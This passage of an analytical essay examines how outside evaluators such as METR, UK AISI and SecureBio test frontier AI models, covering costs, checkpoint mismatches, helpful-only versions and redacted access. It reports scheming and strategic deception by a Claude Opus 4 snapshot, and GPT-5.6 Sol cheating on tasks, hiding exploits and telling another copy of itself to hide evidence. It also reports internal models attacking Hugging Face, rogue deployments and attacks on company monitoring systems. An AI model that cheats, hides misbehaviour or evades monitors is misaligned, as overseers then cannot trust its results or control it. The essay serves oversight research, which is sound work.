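| One UK AISI hacking attempt, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most | UK AISI |
| One Irregular hacking attempt, up to 1,000 turns | Under $1 for easier tasks, usually up to $20 for harder ones, nearly $100 for a few | UK AISI |
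| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one run | About $17,000 to $50,000 | ARC Prize |
| One human tester on ARC-AGI-3, 90 minutes | $115, plus $5 per game completed | ARC Prize |

A hacking attempt is cheap, but evaluators need many. McFadyen and colleagues used UK AISI's set of short hacking tasks, making five attempts at each of 71 tasks. At $10 an attempt, that is about $3,550 per model, which most evaluators could afford. McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, however, took nearly 24,000 runs.

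Paying people can cost more than paying for tokens. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to measure human performance. If each came for one session, their basic pay was about $57,500. Specialists cost more per person. At an assumed $150 an hour, one expert's attempt at UK AISI's 20-hour corporate attack task would cost $3,000, the same as 300 of the model's shorter attempts. Studies of whether a model helps novices with laboratory biology probably cost even more, because they need participants, supervision and a laboratory, but no price appears to be public.

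Taxpayers fund UK AISI. METR's donors include the Audacious Project, several foundations and UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other developers have given it access and tokens, and it describes the free tokens as significant.

Free tokens remove a cost that might otherwise exclude a small nonprofit, but they also let the developer influence how hard the evaluator can try. A developer could provide many tokens but set a low rate limit, which caps how many the evaluator can use per minute. Suppose an evaluator wants five attempts at each of 170 tasks, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If every attempt used its full allowance, the total would be about 27 billion tokens. At a million tokens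 per minute, this would take nearly 19 days, longer than the two weeks METR had. Most attempts end sooner, but the hardest tasks, which matter most for finding a model's limits, use the most tokens.

So the cost of tokens looks reasonable for hacking tests. But an evaluator with a large grant could still lack fine-tuning access, a workable rate limit or the right settings, because only the developer can provide them.

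### When to stop

Evaluators can't prove that a model has reached the limit of its abilities, however much they test it, because the next attempt might succeed. They can only show that more effort has stopped helping. McFadyen and colleagues treated a score as levelling off if, at the end of the test, it was rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all ten models on the short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

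UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. Readers could then tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test that ended too soon. But a score can level off with one scaffold and rise with another, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have no hope of succeeding. UK AISI recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success.

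That budget may be too small to find a model's limits. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If price is proportional to tokens and a long attempt costs $10, a short one costs 40 cents, so each success costs an average of $8 with short attempts and about $33 with long ones. An attacker with many easy targets would choose short attempts. An evaluator who did the same would miss every task that the model can solve only in a long attempt.

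The usual reply is that evaluators need to spend only as much as a realistic attacker would, even if that doesn't reveal everything the model can do, because an ability that is very expensive to draw out poses little threat. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Rob Bowley calculated from UK AISI's results for Mythos that a human expert could do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. On those figures, an attacker who could hire such an expert would gain little from the model.

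This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't justify small budgets. A gang that expected to make $100,000 from one break-in could pay for 10,000 attempts at $10 each and still break even. It could make all of them on one target, while an evaluator has to divide its budget among many tasks. Token prices also fall, so an attack that is too expensive when the evaluator reports may be affordable a year later with the same model. The evaluator would have to estimate what attackers could afford over the whole time the model is available.

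The reply also doesn't cover risks that involve no outside attacker. If the concern is that a model could automate AI research or escape its developer's control, the relevant budget is what the developer spends running the model internally. Few evaluators could match that without the developer's help.

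## Is the model that was tested the model that is used?

An evaluator with plenty of time and tokens can still give a misleading result if it tests a different model from the one people end up using. This can happen in four ways:

- The evaluator tests an early checkpoint, and the developer goes on training the model.
- The evaluator needs a helpful-only version but gets one that refuses dangerous requests.
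- The developer changes the model after release, or gives it new tools.
- The company uses a stronger model internally that no outsider has tested.

The clearest public example of a developer submitting one model for testing and releasing another comes from Chatbot Arena, a ranking run by LMArena that shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which they prefer. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which soon appeared in second place. The programmer Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first assumed this was the released model, then noticed that Meta's announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version". The entry gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the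 entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena later ranked the released version below several older models, and a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it 32nd.

Meta had also tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Picking the highest-scoring variant inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good. If 27 equally good variants each got a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

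In a dangerous-capability test, the developer would want to pick the lowest score. Suppose a developer submits five near-identical checkpoints of a dangerous model to a test with 90% sensitivity, and the errors are independent. The test has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of flagging all five, so there is a 41% chance that at least one passes and the developer has a clean report to publish. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this with a safety test.

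### Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and added that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It said most of the problem arose because the snapshot readily obeyed harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). It found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. Anthropic did not think this omission was the only cause, and it had to change its training in several ways to fix the problem.

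Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from similar scenarios in its own automated audits that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use.

Apollo later ran its tests on the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published the comparison in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. When given a goal without emphasis, or no goal at all, the released model schemed about half as often as the earlier version, though still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When it was told emphatically that only the goal mattered, the overall rate did not change significantly, with scheming less common on four tasks and more common on three.

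So tests of the early snapshot overstated the released model's tendency to scheme in one setting and were about right in the other. This is slightly at odds with Anthropic's explanation. If the main problem was too much obedience to system prompts, one might expect the biggest improvement where the prompts were most forceful. But Apollo's forceful prompts set goals such as promoting renewable energy, which isn't harmful in itself, so training against harmful prompts may not have changed how the model responded to them.

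Apollo Research remained unsure whether its advice had been right or overly cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or which safeguards would accompany the release. It also found that people sometimes misunderstood the advice after the system card came out, and suggested narrower wording that recommended further safety training before deployment.

There is less to compare for GPT-4.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days and ran quick experiments using a scaffold designed for a different model, o1. It estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. OpenAI ran a final set of automated tests on the launched model. The difference between the checkpoint and the launched model probably mattered little, because METR's results agreed with those OpenAI had shared and GPT-4.5 was weaker than o1 on most of OpenAI's dangerous-capability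 tests. METR's result would have left more doubt if the model had been near a threshold.

Testing an early checkpoint can produce both false negatives and false positives. Developers often add abilities late in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so the test may miss a dangerous capability. They also do much of their safety training late, so the test may reveal bad behaviour that the released model no longer shows.

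### Versions that refuse

To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator needs the model to try. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that block hazardous questions, but the model itself could still refuse to answer.

On SecureBio's written knowledge tests, the newer checkpoint refused fewer than 5% of questions. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks in designing a protein that could have harmful uses, the checkpoint refused so often that SecureBio had difficulty drawing conclusions. Refusals also kept two of SecureBio's experts from finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own areas of virology.

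On ABLE's planning task, the model refused in every run, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original one. An evaluator who scored every refusal as zero would have underestimated both the model's ability and the help a user could get.

Leaving out the refused questions creates a different problem. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in a test on dangerous human pathogens, but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. It may know more, or it may have answered only the easier questions.

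Two months later, OpenAI also gave SecureBio a "railfree" (helpful-only) version of GPT-5.6 Sol. One task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening used by companies that sell DNA. The launch candidate, with its safeguards, refused outright. The railfree version set a record. It usually found a known method that defeats one commercial screening algorithm, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. SecureBio could not have discovered this ability by testing only the launch candidate.

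Even helpful-only versions can withhold detail. Anthropic read the reasoning of a helpful-only Claude Opus 4 on a test about making influenza virus. In about 2% of the transcripts, the model planned to give less detail to avoid causing harm.

A helpful-only result does not measure what the public can get from the released model, so an evaluator also has to test that model's safeguards. SecureBio tested them after GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%.

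### Changes after the test

Even a test of the exact version that the developer releases can go out of date. On 3 June 2026, nearly eight weeks after SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with further training for biology research, and OpenAI found it better than the original at beneficial biological work. SecureBio's April results are therefore a poor guide to what Rosalind can do in biology. OpenAI restricted the model to vetted scientific and government partners, which lowers the risk. OpenAI reported no new results for other subjects because, it said, the model's abilities there were comparable to GPT-5.5's.

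A developer can also change what a model can do without training it further. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it does more computation in parallel when answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, and OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computation could materially affect the risk. Extra attempts raise scores a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others, so the value of those proxies depends on the quality of that judgement. New tools and scaffolds raise the same problem, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

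### Models that stay inside the company

In September 2026, Kelly relayed OpenAI and Anthropic's refusal to give UK AISI their next models. The refusal seems to have been only partial, because UK AISI's December results on monitoring included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. CAISI may also have tested models that UK AISI did not get.

Outsiders know even less about models that have no release date. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that staff at both companies thought some unreleased models might be too dangerous to release. These fears are a reason to want outside testing, but a poor substitute for it. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that companies have often not deployed safeguards internally. An internal model may therefore be more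 capable and less restricted than the public one.

A test before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during the company's own testing. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Periodic reviews can cover some of the time before release. METR ran one exercise in February and March 2026 and another from August to October, but a model that a company began using in April could have gone unexamined for four months.

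### Testing early or late

Evaluators who start early have time to build tests and investigate unexpected results, but the model they test is unfinished. Waiting for the final checkpoint avoids this problem but may leave only days for testing. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations also take up the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

The effort model, in which good access gave 57% detection after one week and 88% after four, allows a rough comparison between four weeks with an early checkpoint and one week with the final model. Testing the early checkpoint helps only if it already has the dangerous ability. If it does in fewer than about 64% of cases, one week with the final model is better. The share is more likely to be that low when the developer still plans a lot of training.

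Some evaluators have had the disadvantages of both, as METR did with GPT-4.5. UK AISI's short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also used an early snapshot, according to the system card that miclchen quotes.

### Several checkpoints, lists of changes and retests

Giving evaluators several checkpoints avoids part of the trade-off. They can build and debug their tests on an early checkpoint, then rerun them on the last. The results would also show whether an ability grew during training. To prevent developers from choosing among results, Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. The same rules would suit safety tests. But the evaluator would still have to trust the developer about which checkpoint is final. SecureBio worded this carefully for GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that the checkpoint it tested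 "was stated to be" the representative launch candidate.

When a developer states what has changed in a model, evaluators know where to look. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Report* judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, with no changes critical to risk in its architecture, its training incentives or what it had the means to do, so METR could build on its earlier work on GPT-5. The accuracy of such a statement depends on the developer's honesty and on how well the developer knows its own training. Before Anthropic noticed the missing dataset for Claude Opus 4, it could have given an account of the training that was honest but wrong on an important point.

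Retesting measures the effect of a change directly. Nobody could have predicted from a list of Anthropic's fixes that scheming would halve in one of Apollo's settings and stay much the same in the other. Developers already retest some updates. When Anthropic updated Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1, it published an addendum, the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, with new behavioural audits and new tests of biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities. But the developer usually decides which changes are material enough to need a retest. A short automated test after every update would take little effort and leave less to the developer's judgement, although it would only catch changes in the abilities it covers.

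### Proving which model answered

Evaluators who query a model through a developer's interface usually have no proof of which model produced the answers. Cryptography could in principle provide that proof. When the model is tested, the developer would publish its hash, a short code calculated from all the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. After release, each answer would come with proof that it was computed from weights with the same hash.

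The two main ways to produce the proof are zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the weights. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that can sign a record of which program it is running and on what data, so users must trust the chip's maker. Charnock and colleagues mention both as ways to give outsiders deeper access without exposing secrets. They think these tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale, and note that enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

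A matching hash would rule out a swap like Llama 4's, but it would not cover the filters, system prompt or tools around the model unless the developer included them in the proof. If the hashes differed, nobody could tell from them whether the developer had fixed a trivial fault or added a dangerous ability, so the model would still need retesting.

The evaluator can already run a cruder check by saving the model's answers to a few hundred prompts before release, putting the same prompts to the public version many times, and comparing the two sets statistically. This would probably detect a very different model, but could easily miss a change confined to one subject. It would work better if the developer kept the tested version available, which Charnock and colleagues recommend so that others can repeat the evaluation.

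Neither method helps with undisclosed internal models, because an evaluator can only check the identity of a model it is allowed to query.

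## Does deeper access lead to firm conclusions?

Between August 2025 and November 2026, METR worked with developers under several arrangements, some of which let it examine internal models or a company's research records. Comparing these arrangements is probably the best way to see what deeper access achieves in practice. The comparison is rough because the models, the questions and METR's methods also changed.

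OpenAI gave METR three weeks with GPT-5, let it read the model's chains of thought, and answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters that testing alone can't settle. METR later asked similar questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the answers are true, they rule out some of the ways a reassuring test result could mislead. But an evaluator can't tell from the answers alone whether the developer is being honest, or how well it understands its own training.

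Readers of the GPT-5 report couldn't judge the assurances for themselves either. According to Sato, a METR staff member, METR redacted details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

### Internal models at four companies

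METR had much deeper access for its Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it could read the raw chains of thought of four companies' internal models. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

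Opportunity is especially hard to judge from outside because it depends on a company's internal defences. In a separate exercise that fed into the report, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in March. Findings like these are about as firm as an evaluator can get, because a working attack proves that the weakness exists even if the tester missed other things.

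The overall judgement was much less firm. "Plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and readers would have learned little about which had the weakest monitoring.

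### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

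Some invented numbers show how sensitive h can be to cheating. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks it succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, gets a passing score by cheating in another 30%, and fails in the rest. The evaluator can treat the cheating in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 40% | 12 hours |
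| Discard | 57% | 23 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 141 hours |

If the model had cheated in 35% of the long runs instead of 30%, counting the cheating runs as successes would have given a time horizon of about 3,200 hours. The curve flattens as the success rate on long tasks approaches the rate on short ones, so it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task anyone has tried.

Something similar happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would later face. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and the 11.3-hour figure itself had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

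OpenAI had given METR the model's raw reasoning and a helpful-only version, but neither could solve this problem. Reading the reasoning can help an evaluator recognise cheating, but it doesn't reveal whether the model could have done the task honestly. The helpful-only version removes refusals, which weren't the difficulty. METR lacked a set of long tasks that the model couldn't cheat on.

Claude Mythos Preview had exposed another limit of the same instrument. METR's suite contained few tasks long enough to find where that model began to fail, so the upper end of the curve rested on very little data. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Their evidence came from public models, so the difficulty also affects evaluations that developers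 can't restrict.

METR reached a firmer view of GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct. It saw cheating and concealment directly, and OpenAI told it about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because it reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring had caught this behaviour, it would probably also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

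The argument is sensible, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to study whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI itself. No test of a single model could answer these questions.

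The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the team worked roughly 1,100 hours, compared with 240 for the blue team in the sandbagging game.

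*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, it had very deep information about those models but no access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence that readers can see is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score built from many benchmarks:

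| Basis | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how difficulty varies between tasks, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

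The access clearly helped with part of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could attribute the acceleration to a single jump when Mythos arrived. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier. METR could also confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which would have been very hard without the company's own figures.

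The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. If so, and if the rate had doubled, other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times its old level. One researcher told METR that AI help had led staff to try many more ideas, because each idea used to take a day or two to implement. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

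Anthropic's own staff could not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI, and they knew more about the company's research than any evaluator could learn in 11 weeks. This suggests that lack of access was no longer the main obstacle. Nobody could observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in the same year without AI, so METR would have had to make a judgement even with complete records.

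METR hit one limit that was purely about access. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### The private and public versions of a risk report

Anthropic published two Risk Reports in 2026 with its arguments about how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed parts of both, with different amounts of access.

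The February report put the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field at "very low". METR (2026) received some additional private material for its review, but the most serious problems were in the report's argument. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

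METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So a careful reader with modest access could find that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but METR needed other evidence to judge the risk.

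The August report called for deeper access. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", although its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR read both the public and private versions of the report as part of its work inside the company, and Brinsa compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

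METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is the METR finding closest to what a company auditor is supposed to catch. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was more reassuring than the private version. Testing a model would not have uncovered this, and an evaluator who had read only the public report would have had nothing to compare it with.

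METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less definite about the risk itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a related threshold, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible reason. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

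METR's range doesn't settle whether the factor is above 2. The figures METR would not have been surprised by, 1.3 and 3, are almost equally far from 2 in proportional terms, so the range taken at face value implies roughly even odds that the factor is above 2. The policy's baseline is also stricter than METR's, since it uses the fastest earlier rate. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. Deeper access replaced a public statement that the factor was below 2 with roughly even odds. This is an improvement if the evidence is really that uncertain, but a rule that depends on whether the factor is above 2 would still be hard to apply.

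METR had much less information when it reviewed another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was relatively light and relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Reviewers with only the report can test its reasoning, but they can't compare its claims with the underlying data.

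### What readers can check

An evaluator can be right without giving anyone else the means to confirm it. METR's agreements with developers differed in how much control the developer kept over publication:

| METR's work | Developer's control over publication | Effect, according to METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Some material redacted | None on the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Could withdraw early or redact its own information, but not veto the report | No important redactions except where noted |
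| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Had to approve the published post | None on conclusions or tone |
| Review of misalignment section, October 2026 | Could veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

METR had fairly strong formal rights in its assessment at Anthropic. It could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Yet readers could check less of the reasoning than in the light review that Anthropic could veto, because METR's deeper investigation relied more on material that Anthropic didn't want competitors to see.

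METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most alarming claim, and Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

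Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers accelerate. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but also described the details as commercially sensitive. The first reason deserves some weight, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risks that come with faster research. But both reasons apply to the same material, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic withheld for safety and how much for profit. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

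Outsiders can still test whether the published numbers are consistent. Cotra used a simple economic model to test the claim that the pace of progress had doubled. In the model, progress depends on two inputs, training compute and better algorithms. If growth in training compute hasn't changed, algorithms must account for the whole speedup, so they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times as fast.

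Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their labour and their experimental compute matter equally, the rate of improvement in algorithms is proportional to

√(labour × experimental compute).

With experimental compute fixed, a speedup of two to three times requires the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then allowed for good ideas getting harder to find, which raised the estimate to about ten times, close to the 12 times staff had reported in polls.

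The match isn't strong support for METR's estimate. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and different assumptions about compute or diminishing returns would change it substantially. Staff may also have overestimated how much AI helps them. The calculation also doesn't test METR's claim about the cause, because it assumes that AI produced the doubling and works out how large AI's contribution would have to be. Cotra notes that METR's actual reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

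Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. This may well be true, since METR saw more evidence than it could publish and its staff had little to gain from exaggerating. But a reader who accepts the conclusion for that reason is trusting METR, much as METR trusted OpenAI's answers about GPT-5. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the full report.

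### What earlier testing had missed

Another way to judge evaluators' conclusions is to compare them with later incidents, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing internally. In the spring, the external evaluator METR had warned that agents inside the big developers could plausibly start small rogue deployments, and that this risk was growing. It had not predicted an attack on another company.

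On 26 June, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, its last of an OpenAI model before July. METR had concentrated on what the model could do because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models. The July attack also depended on what models were inclined to do. METR had noticed bad inclinations in GPT-5.6 Sol, including cheating and concealment, but had treated OpenAI's ability to catch them as a good sign.

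The grounds for that reassurance later looked weaker. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, these were in the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so some may already have existed when METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

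In June, METR inferred from several real incidents caught by OpenAI's monitoring that it would also catch more serious misbehaviour. The vulnerabilities don't prove that inference wrong, since a system can have vulnerabilities that no model has yet used. But a model trying to avoid detection could have looked for them. Three weeks of attacking the monitoring gave much better evidence about it than a list of the incidents it had caught, because such a list can't include the ones it missed.

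Some failures occur outside the model. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered some conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web reported the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic itself had not noticed it earlier. An evaluator could have tested the filters thoroughly, found that they worked, and still not known that they were off for some of the company's traffic. Detecting the gap would have required records of where the filters were running.

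Testing did stop the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), attributes the decision to the company's own tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's alignment standards. An external evaluator might have reached the same view, but OpenAI already had the model, the results and the power to cancel the launch.

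### METR's independence

During METR's time at Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how developers train them. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator, compared the role to that of supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the idea, according to Chan and Huamani.

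*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, raises the question of how to ensure that such access leads to useful results. Its title fits METR's experience. METR could not get a reliable time horizon from access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning because the tasks were unsuitable, but it reached a clear finding from Anthropic's private report because it had a specific public claim to compare with it. An embedded evaluator would probably learn more by starting with claims that the company's records could disprove than by looking around for signs of trouble.

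In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) gives the short answer "No" and objects most strongly to METR's lack of independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR itself would probably have to step aside if it were held to the independence rules for financial auditors.

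Gyges also objects that METR accepts free tokens worth millions of dollars from developers, and that it has received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme whose funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the $10 million was always meant to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

METR's report on Anthropic, published seven weeks after this criticism, is some evidence against the charge of capture. METR wrote that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, and stated openly that the company had redacted most of the key evidence. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. (A financial auditor would probably have taken that person off the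 team.)

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the findings mostly agreed with what Anthropic's leaders were already saying. Amodei had warned in September about AI's growing ability to build its successors, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that Anthropic strongly disputed would be a harder test of METR's independence. The abandoned check on how the company divides its compute might have produced such a finding, since it directly concerned how seriously Anthropic takes safety.

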